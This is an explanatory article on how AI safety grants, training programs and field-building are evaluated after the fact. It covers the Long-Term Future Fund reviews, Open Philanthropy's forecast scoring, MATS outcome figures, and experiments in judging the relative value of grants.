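# Retrospective evaluations of AI safety grants, training programs and field-building

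## What is evaluated, and why it is hard to measure

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists fund much of the work. Some of them, and some of the people who run programs with their money, have done retrospective evaluations, which look back at a finished grant or program and judge what it achieved.

Evaluators have looked at grants, training programs and wider field-building. A fund makes a grant to a person or organization for a stated piece of work, and evaluators later check what came of it, as in an early review of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants. In a training program, a group of newcomers does research, usually under a mentor. Field-building is any work meant to increase the number, skill or coordination of people working on AI safety, including training programs, conferences, university groups and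 career advice.

The field is small, and its funding is growing much faster than the evidence about what that funding achieves. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time workers in the field, up from 400 in 2022. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If it does, about two thirds of the three-year total will have been committed in 2026, too recently for anyone to have judged the results.

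### The funders and the programs

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One of its three main AI teams works only on bringing people into the field, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025 (Bergal, 2026, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*).

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), by contrast, made mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. Until 2024 it gave out $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its managers closed it in August 2026. They did not pass its name on to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because they thought the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people (*Closing the LTFF*, 2026). A donor can therefore learn little about the new fund from an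 evaluation of the old one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 has also organized them for Moskovitz. It allocated $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Manifund, which publishes the funder bulletin, is also a small funder. It gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who make grants on their own judgment.

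MATS has the longest published record of outcomes among the training programs. This research fellowship pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months, and it made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026). AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a low-cost, mostly online program in which newcomers do a team research project. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* (Ellen, 2026) puts the basic cost of an edition at up to $126,000. SPAR, a remote mentorship program, is larger than either. Kairos (2026), which runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses and in 2026 also made more than 1,200 small grants.

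### From money to lower risk

All this spending rests on one chain of reasoning. Money pays for an activity, such as a fellowship. The activity produces outputs, mostly papers, and leads some participants into careers in the field. Some of those people do useful research. If AI developers or governments use the research, the risk of catastrophe falls.

MATS publishes figures for several of these steps in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the size of its first grant.

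| Step | What an evaluator can look at | The case of MATS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Grants, budgets | A first grant of $250,000 in 2019 |
| Activity | Participants, weeks, mentors | 631 participants since late 2021 |
| Outputs | Papers, citations | More than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations |
| Careers | Jobs, new organizations | 75% of alumni working in the field |
| Useful research | Expert opinion | No agreed measure |
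| Lower risk | Nothing directly | No measure |

Nearly all evaluations measure only outputs or careers. Evaluators can count papers and jobs from public sources such as conference proceedings and LinkedIn. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 training programs, and the headline results it quotes from LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact and MATS are all shares of alumni in some kind of job.

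Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to the audit that most of the value of AI safety work lies in reducing the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Nobody can observe that reduction in the near term, and more immediate measures may be badly misleading. One example from the discussion is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. A grant that paid for an early paper on it would score very well on citations and careers, even though people in the field still disagree about whether the technique has been good or bad for safety.

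Measured cost-effectiveness varies widely in global health. GiveWell, which recommends health charities based on trial evidence, looks for programs at least six times as cost-effective as its benchmark, a threshold it lowered from eight times in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). AI safety has no comparable outcome measure, so Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in the letter, can credit the health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives but can say only that the AI grants "jumpstarted the field".

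### One career, several claims on it

Even the countable steps are hard to interpret. Suppose a software engineer, Ines, joins an online research camp in the spring and a mentored fellowship in the autumn. A fund then gives her a grant to continue her work for six months, after which an AI lab hires her for its safety team. The camp, the fellowship and the fund can each truthfully list her as a success.

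Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or program. For example, Ines might attend a camp, receive a grant and complete a fellowship before becoming a researcher. If she would have had a 40% chance of getting her job without the fellowship, the fellowship's impact is 0.6 of a researcher. If her chance would have been 50% without the grant and 70% without the camp, their impacts are 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 1.4 researchers, although only one person was hired, because each figure is calculated by removing one source of help and keeping the other two. The total can also be too low. If either the camp or the fellowship would have been enough without the other, each has an impact of zero, even though Ines would not have got the job without at least one of them.

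Attribution means dividing the credit for one outcome among the things that contributed to it, and here the shares do have to add up to 100%. Splitting the credit in proportion to the three impacts gives the fellowship 43%, the grant 36% and the camp 21%, but other rules are just as defensible. A donor who adds up the three organizations' success stories counts the same researcher three times.

Credit is similarly hard to divide for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their users and developers. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that his personal grant from the LTFF was "super important" and that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credited the people who urged him to start it and the donors who provided its first funding. Manifund (2026), in a post raising money for its regranting, lists the $335,000 it gave Apollo in 2023 among its best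 grants, but notes that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already given $2 million.

Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. If the runner-up for Ines's job would have done it 80% as well, the lab gains only a fifth of her work by hiring her, and the fellowship's contribution drops from 0.6 of a researcher to 0.12. To find this out, evaluators would have to ask employers about the candidates they turned down. None of the 17 programs has published anything on this.

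A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that arises because a program admitted people who would have done well anyway. The fellowship took Ines because she was already skilled and driven, so she might have got the job without it. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, said in 2024 that his students enrolled because the subject already interested them, so he could never know which of their later steps were due to the course. The usual remedy is a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. Their careers give an estimate of what participants would have done without the program.

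Response bias is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. If Ines's fellowship writes to 100 alumni and 40 reply, of whom 36 work in AI safety, the program can report 90%. But the true figure is 66% if half of the 60 who did not reply also work in the field, and 48% if only a fifth of them do. MATS warns that people chose whether to answer its 2025 alumni survey, which drew 123 replies, and that the answers lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

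### Why the spread of results matters to a funder

Dispersion is how much impact varies between grants, programs or people. Many people in AI safety believe that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few of these account for much of the total. On that view, one member of Ines's cohort might found an organization that has more impact than all the others' work combined.

If a fund makes 100 grants of equal size, and five turn out to be worth 100 units each and the other 95 one unit each, the five account for 84% of the total value of 595 units. Improving every ordinary grant by a fifth would add 19 units, while replacing one ordinary grant with a sixth large success would add 99. If the same 595 units were spread evenly, at about six per grant, no single grant would matter much, and improving 95 of them by a fifth would add 113 units. A funder who believes the value of grants is heavy-tailed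 should therefore concentrate on finding exceptional grants and accept many failures, while one who doesn't should concentrate on improving the average grant.

A heavy tail also makes small evaluations unreliable. An evaluator who draws ten of the 100 grants at random has a 58% chance of missing all five large ones, and will then report an average value of 1. If the sample includes one large grant, the average is 10.9. No sample of ten gives an average close to the true one, which is 5.95.

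Manifund bases the case in its fundraising post on an outlier. In August 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Treating the early grant as if it were a share in a company, Manifund estimates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that its regranting has cost in total. But this measures success by a later grant, so the evaluation is still at the first step of the chain, money. It shows that a much larger funder came to agree with Manifund's regrantors, which is some evidence of their good judgment, but it doesn't show whether the research was useful.

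People also disagree about what a heavy tail implies for training programs. An organizer at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, wrote in reply to the audit that in a group of 15, the best three often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the course exists mainly for them. He called the estimate rough and circumstantial. In response to a similar point, Thomas-Walters noted that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find their own way into the field. For example, if a top participant is worth 100 units and had a 90% chance of entering the field anyway, while an ordinary participant is worth 5 and had a 20% chance, the program adds an expected 10 units through the first and 4 through the second. The top participant has 20 times the impact of the ordinary one but only 2.5 times the counterfactual impact. Evidence that people's impact varies enormously therefore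 does not settle how much programs differ in their effects.

### Four questions to put to any evaluation

A reader can test any published evaluation by asking what was counted, who was missing from the data, what the results were compared with, and who judged them. These questions apply, for example, to a figure Kairos published in 2026 when it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving. It reported that around 80 people had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs.

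Kairos counted jobs, using a fairly strict definition of which organizations qualify. That is clearer than BlueDot's claim, quoted in the audit, that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, with no definition of such a role. But a count of jobs doesn't show how much sooner a program brought people into the field, which Kidd says is the main goal of MATS. If a fellowship brings Ines in nine months early, it has added nine months of her work, which is far less than a career.

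Kairos used an AI agent to search for everyone in its program records, and staff then checked each match by hand. This avoids the response bias of a survey but will miss people whose jobs leave no public trace, and Kairos calls its figure conservative. Surveys are the more common method, and only two of the 17 programs in the audit published a response rate.

Kairos is weaker on the comparison. It believes that a large fraction of the 80 made their move mainly because of its programs, based on surveys taken before and after and on the fact that many had dealt with no other program. But it has no comparison group, and neither does any other program that Thomas-Walters audited. All of them score their applicants and reject most, so they could look up the careers of those they narrowly rejected.

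Kairos also evaluated itself, which is normal. Of the 17 programs, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd attributed this to the camp's trouble raising money, and said better-funded programs had little reason to do the same. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never released the results. Outside evaluators would have less of a stake in the results, but they would need to know the research well, and most people with that knowledge work for the funders, the programs or the labs. Kidd wrote that he would pay for an independent evaluator himself if it weren't a conflict of interest.

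## Judging past grants against what was expected of them

Nobody can measure how much a grant has lowered the risk from AI, so some evaluators ask whether it did what the funder expected. They can work out those expectations from the reasons the funder published at the time. Alternatively, the funder can write down forecasts before paying and score them later.

### Twenty-three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

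In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere graded 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Every grantee had by then had at least two years to produce results. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000 in total, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Sempere worked almost entirely from public information. He searched for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people in the field post their work. He kept the searches short, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) had published some of its reasoning when it announced the grants, and Sempere took the fund's expectations from that reasoning, without seeing the applications. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose, or something about as valuable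 if the plan had changed.

| Grade | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere published only two of the evaluations in detail. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. At the time of the grant, his videos drew about 20,000 views each. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere graded the grant "more successful than expected" and estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. Two grants divided by the nine videos' 963,000 total views come to 8 cents. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the LTFF deserves only part of the credit.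 Still, Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

View counts don't measure whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society. Sempere wrote that these effects are what matter, but he could not measure them. He also did not estimate how many people would have watched without the grant. If Miles's audience would have grown to 80,000 a video anyway, two grants bought 243,000 extra views at 32 cents each.

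The other published evaluation is of a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow. This time Sempere wrote to the grantee, who told him that the grant had kept the hub going until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere graded the grant "as successful as expected". He thought the case for the hub's impact was about as strong as it had been three years earlier, so he had learned little about whether the hub was worth $50,000.

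### Five success rates from one table

The share of grants that succeeded depends on how one defines success and how one counts the six grants Sempere could find little about.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat expectations | 6 of 23 grants | 26% |
| Met or beat expectations, by money | $325,750 of $803,650 | 41% |
| Met or beat expectations | 11 of 23 grants | 48% |
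| Met or beat expectations, unknowns left out | 11 of 17 grants | 65% |
| Met or beat expectations, unknowns all counted as successes | 17 of 23 grants | 74% |

Sempere himself put the success rate at 30 to 40%, without showing how he got it. That is lower than the 48% found by weighting grants equally, but close to the rate weighted by grant size. It is also close to the 35% found by counting only grants that beat expectations as successes and excluding those with unknown outcomes.

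Probably only some of the unknown grants failed. Sempere first suspected that they had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The unknown grants averaged $48,000, against $30,000 for the other 17, so his searches found almost nothing for more than a third of the money.

In June 2021 Sempere, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, also counted two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in the review, "out of 24 grants" (his table has 23). He did not say which grants they affected. If each significant mistake misclassified one grant, the 48% could be anything from 39% to 57%. That range is wide, but still smaller than the gap between the definitions.

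Sempere also noticed that grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This is plausible, but his method would exaggerate the difference, since a short web search finds more about people who already have a public record. Only one of the grants paid for someone to learn new skills, so the review provides almost no evidence about that type of grant. Other evaluators have used such grants as a benchmark for the cost of a new researcher.

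Sempere graded fewer than 3% of the LTFF's grants, all from the fund's early years. According to EA Funds, the fund's parent organization, the LTFF made more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure.

### Why the grades hide large differences in value

Suppose a fund expects a weekend workshop to be worth 2 units and a new research group to be worth 200. The workshop turns out to be worth 4 and the group 150. On Sempere's scale, the workshop is "more successful than expected" and the group is "not as successful as hoped for", although the group was worth almost 38 times as much.

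The table of grades would look the same whether value was spread evenly across the grants or came almost entirely from one. Suppose each of the six grants that beat expectations was worth 3 units, each of the five that met them 2, each of the three that fell a little short 1, and the failures nothing. The total would be 31 units, with each of the top six contributing about a tenth. If one of the top six was instead worth 1,000 units, it would make up 97% of the total, but no grade would change. A reader of the review made the same point about the actual results, adding that the most valuable grant could even be one of the disappointments. Sempere agreed that the lack of any measure of total value was one of the weakest parts of his review.

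For the same reason, a success rate is a poor guide to whether a fund takes the right amount of risk. Sempere found his figure a little disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund that accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. Another reader thought so many successes meant the LTFF was being too cautious. The grades can't show which of them is right. A fund that succeeds half the time with grants worth 2 units averages 1 unit per grant, while a fund that succeeds one time in 20 with grants worth 100 averages 5. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, tells donors to expect little or no return from most of its grants.

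The grades are better evidence of whether the fund managers were too optimistic. Of the 17 grants with enough information, six beat expectations, five met them and six fell short, so there is no sign that the managers routinely expected too much. But Sempere had to infer their expectations from short public write-ups when he could already see how the projects had turned out. Hindsight is much less of a problem if the funder wrote down its expectations when it made the grant.

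### Scoring forecasts made before the grant

For years, Open Philanthropy's staff compared the results of grants with what they had predicted. When they recommended a grant, they could add predictions to their internal write-up, each with a probability and a date, such as a 30% chance that the grantee would achieve a certain result by the end of 2021. The person who made the predictions later marked each one as true, false or not assessed, usually when the grant came up for renewal.

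*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzed the results. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had marked 743 as true or false and 115 as not assessed, and had not yet scored the other 487. The analysis therefore uses 55% of the predictions that were ready. The rest are not a random sample, since many were about active grants that staff expected to look at again.

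Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, but when they were more than 90% confident, they were right only slightly more than half the time. Only eight predictions fell in that group, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. There was a milder sign of it at the low end, where events that staff gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time. After a reader pointed out that the errors at both ends were in the direction of overconfidence, Open Philanthropy fitted a straight line to the whole calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the staff's slope was 0.772 to 0.996, which suggests slight overconfidence across the range.

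Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. About half of the scored predictions came true (382 of 743), so someone who said "50%" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the grants. The Brier score penalizes such uninformative forecasts. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, which is better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

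One can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

0.217 = 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and is highest when half of them do. Resolution measures how well the forecasters gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. Prieto reports a resolution of 0.037, when the maximum possible was 0.25. The remaining term, calibration error, is tiny. So the staff knew roughly how often they would be right, but were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. The second ability is more valuable to a funder choosing between grants.

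Prieto cites his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's explanation that telling which events will happen takes careful research, while staff spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. Staff may also have preferred to predict things they were unsure about, which would keep their probabilities close to 50%. For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had a Brier score of 0.21 on a different set of questions.

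These figures have several limitations. Staff usually scored their own predictions and could have resolved doubtful cases in their own favor without noticing. They also chose what to predict, and only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes, too few to test whether staff were too optimistic about them. Prieto pooled predictions from all of Open Philanthropy's causes, and his examples include company pledges to stop caging hens and a possible COVID-19 vaccine trial. A quarter of the focus areas did no better than always predicting 50%, and he does not say whether AI safety was among them.

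Even perfect forecasts would not show whether the grants were worth making. Most of Prieto's examples are milestones, such as a grantee hiring analysts within three months or having staff in two more European countries. A useless organization can do both on time, and an investigator who gives it a 95% chance of doing so gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. If a funder makes ten speculative grants, gives each a 10% chance of a breakthrough, and gets one, the average score is 0.09, which is also very good, whether the breakthrough is worth ten times the money spent or ten thousand times.

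Open Philanthropy did not expect much more than this from the exercise. In an internal document that Prieto quotes, Muehlhauser favors making predictions partly because staff might never learn whether a grant caused a grantee's success, but could at least check whether their predictions came true. Two of the listed examples come closer to measuring a grant's value. One is an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and the other is a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Both predict an opinion instead of a milestone, and in the first case the opinion is the funder's own. But many grants can earn a "very good", so these predictions can't show how much the best ones differ in value. To learn that, evaluators have to ask for relative value estimates, in which a judge says how many times more one grant was worth than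 another.

### Funders' reviews of their own grants

Manifund took a less formal approach in 2025. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson picked three AI safety grants by Manifund's regrantors that he thought were great and three that he thought were poor fits for the program. He had recently joined Manifund and described his judgments as low-confidence.

| Grant | Amount from regrantors | Richardson's main reason |
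| --- | --- | --- |
| Timaeus, for research | $143,200 | Great: its first funding, so work began months earlier |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Great: good early coverage of the AI company DeepSeek |
| A 2024 overview of AI safety research | $9,000 | Great: fast, and brought in other funders |
| Epoch AI, for a pilot of a new AI benchmark | $200,000 | Poor fit: confidential, and might speed up AI development |
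| Center for AI Safety, for a platform for AI safety articles | $250,000 | Poor fit: the regrantor runs the organization |
| SaferAI, for general support | $100,000 | Poor fit: possibly growing too fast for its managers |

The three poor fits received $550,000, nearly three times as much as the three favorites. Richardson chose the six grants by hand, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Unlike Sempere, he was judging how well grants suited Manifund's regranting program, so a grant could turn out very well and still count as a poor fit. Manifund wants its regrantors to find people and projects that other funders have missed, and the poor fits went mostly to established organizations that already had other support. A colleague added a note saying that these were not necessarily bad grants, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money.

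Some of the grants had few results to judge. The Center for AI Safety had launched its platform, AI Frontiers, only two weeks before, and SaferAI had received its money that February. Richardson is more informative about the older grants. He admits that the 2024 overview got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the 2023 edition, that the planned version for policymakers never appeared, and that one of the regrantors who funded it thought less of the grant than he did. He would still have supported it if he had known this in advance. He thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money, but credits the grant with starting the group several months sooner and making its finances more secure. That is a much more modest claim than the 53-fold growth in value that Manifund later advertised to donors.

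The LTFF discussed its own failures mostly when critics raised them. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) could find no trace of a video game the LTFF had funded almost two years earlier. The fund had granted $100,000 to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. The fund manager who was the main evaluator replied that the grant was bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it again, partly because funders in 2022 had unusually large amounts of money and struggled to find good uses for it.

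In the same discussion, one of the LTFF's managers said that grantees sent progress reports every six months, which the fund used when they reapplied. The fund had also commissioned some retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results. The manager did not say what was wrong with them, but agreed that the fund should evaluate more of its grants in public and suspected that this should be a priority for the next six months. Two years later the fund closed, and *Closing the LTFF* does not review what individual grants achieved.

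Other recent accounts of AI safety funding focus on where the money went. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 89 recommended organizations by what they work on. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, summarized a year's grants in the annual report for its Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

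Cost is part of the reason. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes following up on past funding as a critical part of how its staff learn. But as another LTFF manager pointed out in reply to Nicolae, GiveWell's average grant is over $5 million, while the LTFF's was about $40,000. One reader suggested that a fund should spend 2% of its grant money on outside evaluation. For GiveWell that would be $100,000 per grant. For the LTFF, which made 100 to 200 grants totaling $5–6 million a year, it would have been about $500 to $1,200 per grant. That might buy a day or two of someone's time, enough for a search like Sempere's and perhaps a call to the grantee. A fund could do better by studying a random sample of its grants properly, but when a few grants account for most of the impact, a small sample is likely to miss them.

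Another suggestion in the discussion, which would take almost no effort, was for funders to label their long shots in advance, so that neither they nor their critics could decide afterwards which failures to excuse. A third was to send every grantee a form showing what they had written in their application, ask how far they had got, and check a random sample of the answers.

### Judging the fund instead of its grants

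Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, evaluates whole funds. In 2023 it looked at the LTFF and Longview's fund, spending about 10 researcher-days on each organization, including planning. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF because the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing between them, and plenty of room for more money. It also knew of no clearly better option. It criticized the fund for slow replies to applicants and thin records of the reasons for grants. These findings are about how the fund worked, so donors learned little from them about what its grants had achieved.

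*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) examines individual grants in more detail. Townsend had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and he describes two grants in detail without naming the recipients. For one, he could only say that the reasoning seemed sound, because neither he nor his colleague had direct experience in that technical area. The other was several years old, and Longview had made forecasts about the grantee but had not systematically checked them, which it generally does only when it renews a grant. Townsend checked the forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected.

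There are good reasons to judge Longview's fund by its process. The fund often supports projects that another funder would have paid for anyway, so a grantee's success is weak evidence that a donation to the fund made a difference. The fund was also new, and Townsend notes that experts in this area often disagree about whether a given grant did good or harm. A sensible process is still only indirect evidence of good results. Townsend thought Longview's process had less room for improvement than the LTFF's, but he did not conclude that Longview's grants were more cost-effective. The LTFF was more likely to fund projects that would otherwise have got nothing.

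Townsend also had a conflict of interest, which is disclosed at the start of the report. His organization, Giving What We Can, had launched Longview's fund in 2022 and handled its publicity until partway through the evaluation, and the two organizations shared a legal parent. Townsend admits that the public grant reports his organization wrote had left out the downsides that Longview considered internally.

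Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund and split its own money equally between them. Funds may differ greatly in how much good they do, but 10 researcher-days on each were not enough to find a difference between these two.

Giving What We Can's 2025 round covered only two evaluators of global health charities (*Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*). Its researchers planned to return to the LTFF and Longview's fund afterward (*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*), but had not done so when both funds announced in 2026 that they were closing. That year Giving What We Can approached eight possible subjects for evaluation in catastrophic risk, and only one was ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Giving What We Can plans another round in early 2027, and the Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take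 part.

### Whether to publish verdicts on grantees

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grantee, but shared the full set only privately, including with some of the LTFF's managers. He expected some grantees to find a public evaluation unfair or stressful, and worried that other people would treat them worse after a bad one. He thought most of them had taken a reasonable risk that might not have worked out. His judgments were also speculative, and a wrong one could do disproportionate harm to the grantee. He later found two significant mistakes in 24 grants, which supports his decision, since about one grantee in 12 would have had a seriously mistaken assessment published about them.

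But keeping the assessments private meant that readers could not see which grants he had counted as failures, so they could not tell how strict he was. He published one assessment because the facts about Miles were uncontroversial and public, and the other after asking Matyuhin for permission. Both are favorable. Publishing only with consent would probably produce the same slant on a larger scale, a form of response bias, because people with good results have more reason to agree. Some of the mistakes might also have been found sooner if every grantee had seen a draft.

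People still judge grants in public when the results are private. Nicolae chose the video game because the recipient was a company and not an individual, then wrote that there were "numerous other cases, many even worse" without listing them. Several readers thought the example was cherry-picked but couldn't check, because nobody had published results for the rest of the fund's grants. Without those results, donors learn little when a critic points to the worst grant or a fundraiser points to the best one.

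Outsiders can also misread a failure. Some of Nicolae's readers asked whether the LTFF could take its money back. An LTFF manager answered that, as far as the fund knew, the grantee had worked the promised hours. Someone searching the web can find out that there is no game, but not whether the grantee made an honest attempt or misused the money.

Manifund named the organizations it criticized and published their side. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and made the grant to its platform, objected that two weeks was too soon to judge and that an earlier grant of his would have been a better example. Adam Gleave, the regrantor behind the SaferAI grant, replied that SaferAI was one of very few AI policy organizations to have gained any traction in the EU, and that it could not accept money from Open Philanthropy. Publishing these replies let readers weigh them against Richardson's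 doubts, which works for organizations with staff and several funders. Someone living on a first grant of $30,000 has much more to lose from a bad review and may have no good way to answer it.

The harm to grantees is a good reason to withhold names but a much weaker reason to withhold results. A fund could publish the grade, size, type and rough estimated value of every grant, and name only larger organizations that have had a chance to reply. Donors could then calculate a success rate using their own definition and see whether a few grants account for most of the value. Because the field is so small, people would still recognize some grantees from the descriptions, so a fund might have to group the smallest grants together.

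EA Funds has promised something similar for the Transformative AI Fund. It plans quarterly reports that break grants down by cause, size and impact, with totals that include grants left out of its public database. The first report is due before the end of 2026, when the fund's oldest grants will be only a few months old. Sempere looked at grants that were at least two years old and still could find very little about a quarter of them.

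## Asking several judges how much past grants were worth

A fund that reports its grants by impact, as the Transformative AI Fund plans to, needs someone to judge how much each grant was worth. Judges can do this without a unit such as lives saved by making relative value estimates, such as "grant A was worth three times as much as grant B".

*A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces the idea of asking people for ratios back to Thurstone's work in 1927, and notes that such questions are harder than asking which of two things is better. Sempere (2021), in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, introduced a small web app in which judges give these ratios one pair at a time. Suppose a judge says that A is worth twice as much as B, and B ten times as much as C. A should then be worth 20 times as much as C, but the judge says 100 times when comparing them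 directly. The answers contradict each other, but they agree on the order and suggest that the true ratio is between 20 and 100. Comparing everything with a single reference item would not have revealed the contradiction.

### Nine grants and six judges

In 2022, Sempere tried the method on real grants in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. He recruited six friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants. They judged all the grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI.

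| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UC Berkeley | AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Support for PhD students | $1,135,000 |
| Ought, a research nonprofit | General support | $525,000 |
| University of Oxford | Research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center, a think tank | Seminars on AI policy | $400,000 |
| Two students | Scholarships | $159,000 |
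| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Retraining people for AI safety work | $150,000 |
| AI Impacts, a research group | General support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University | Research on machine learning security | $100,000 |

Sempere's post refers to nine grants but lists only eight, leaving out the scholarships, which appear in his results. Open Philanthropy gives the scholarships' cost as about $159,000 over two years. Its page on the fellowship gives $1,245,000, slightly more than Sempere's figure.

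The judges had to estimate each grant's counterfactual value after the fact. This meant judging the grant rather than the project, since a good project that would have found other money gained little from the grant. Sempere admits that he didn't make clear whether judges should estimate a grant's expected value or the range of values it might have. If a judge thought a grant had a 1% chance of being worth 1,000 units and would otherwise be worth nothing, the judge could reasonably answer either "about 10", the expected value, or "anywhere from 0 to 1,000".

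Each judge first used the app to compare grants in pairs, entering a range for each comparison. A range of "1 to 10" meant the judge was 90% sure that one grant was worth between 1 and 10 times as much as the other. Nine grants make 36 pairs, but the app uses a sorting algorithm to select comparisons, and one judge needed only 20.

The judges then estimated the value of the same grants using a tree of comparisons. The template, *Relative value comparisons within clusters public* (2022), sorts the grants into five clusters, such as AI governance and "influence-seeking interventions", each with one reference grant. A judge compares the other grants in a cluster with its reference grant, then compares each reference grant with "one year of Paul Christiano's work" (Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher). If the Wilson Center's seminars were worth a tenth as much as the Berkeley grant,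 and the Berkeley grant a twentieth of a Christiano-year, the seminars would be worth 0.005 Christiano-years. The tree takes nine estimates, the minimum needed to connect everything, so a judge's estimates cannot contradict each other. But a mistake in valuing a reference grant changes the value of every grant in its cluster.

Sempere showed the judges their two sets of results and asked for a single best guess for each grant. He scaled these guesses to add up to 100. About a month later, he held a one-hour discussion of the grants the judges disagreed on. He then asked them to divide roughly 100 points among the grants again, this time with ranges. Some of them found dividing points less painful than comparing pairs.

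### How far one judge agreed with themselves

The same judge often gave very different answers with the app and with the tree. Five judges used both methods on nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases the two 90% intervals did not overlap. This happened with one grant for one judge and with six for another. Sempere was very surprised. Such gaps would have been rare if the judges' intervals had been well calibrated.

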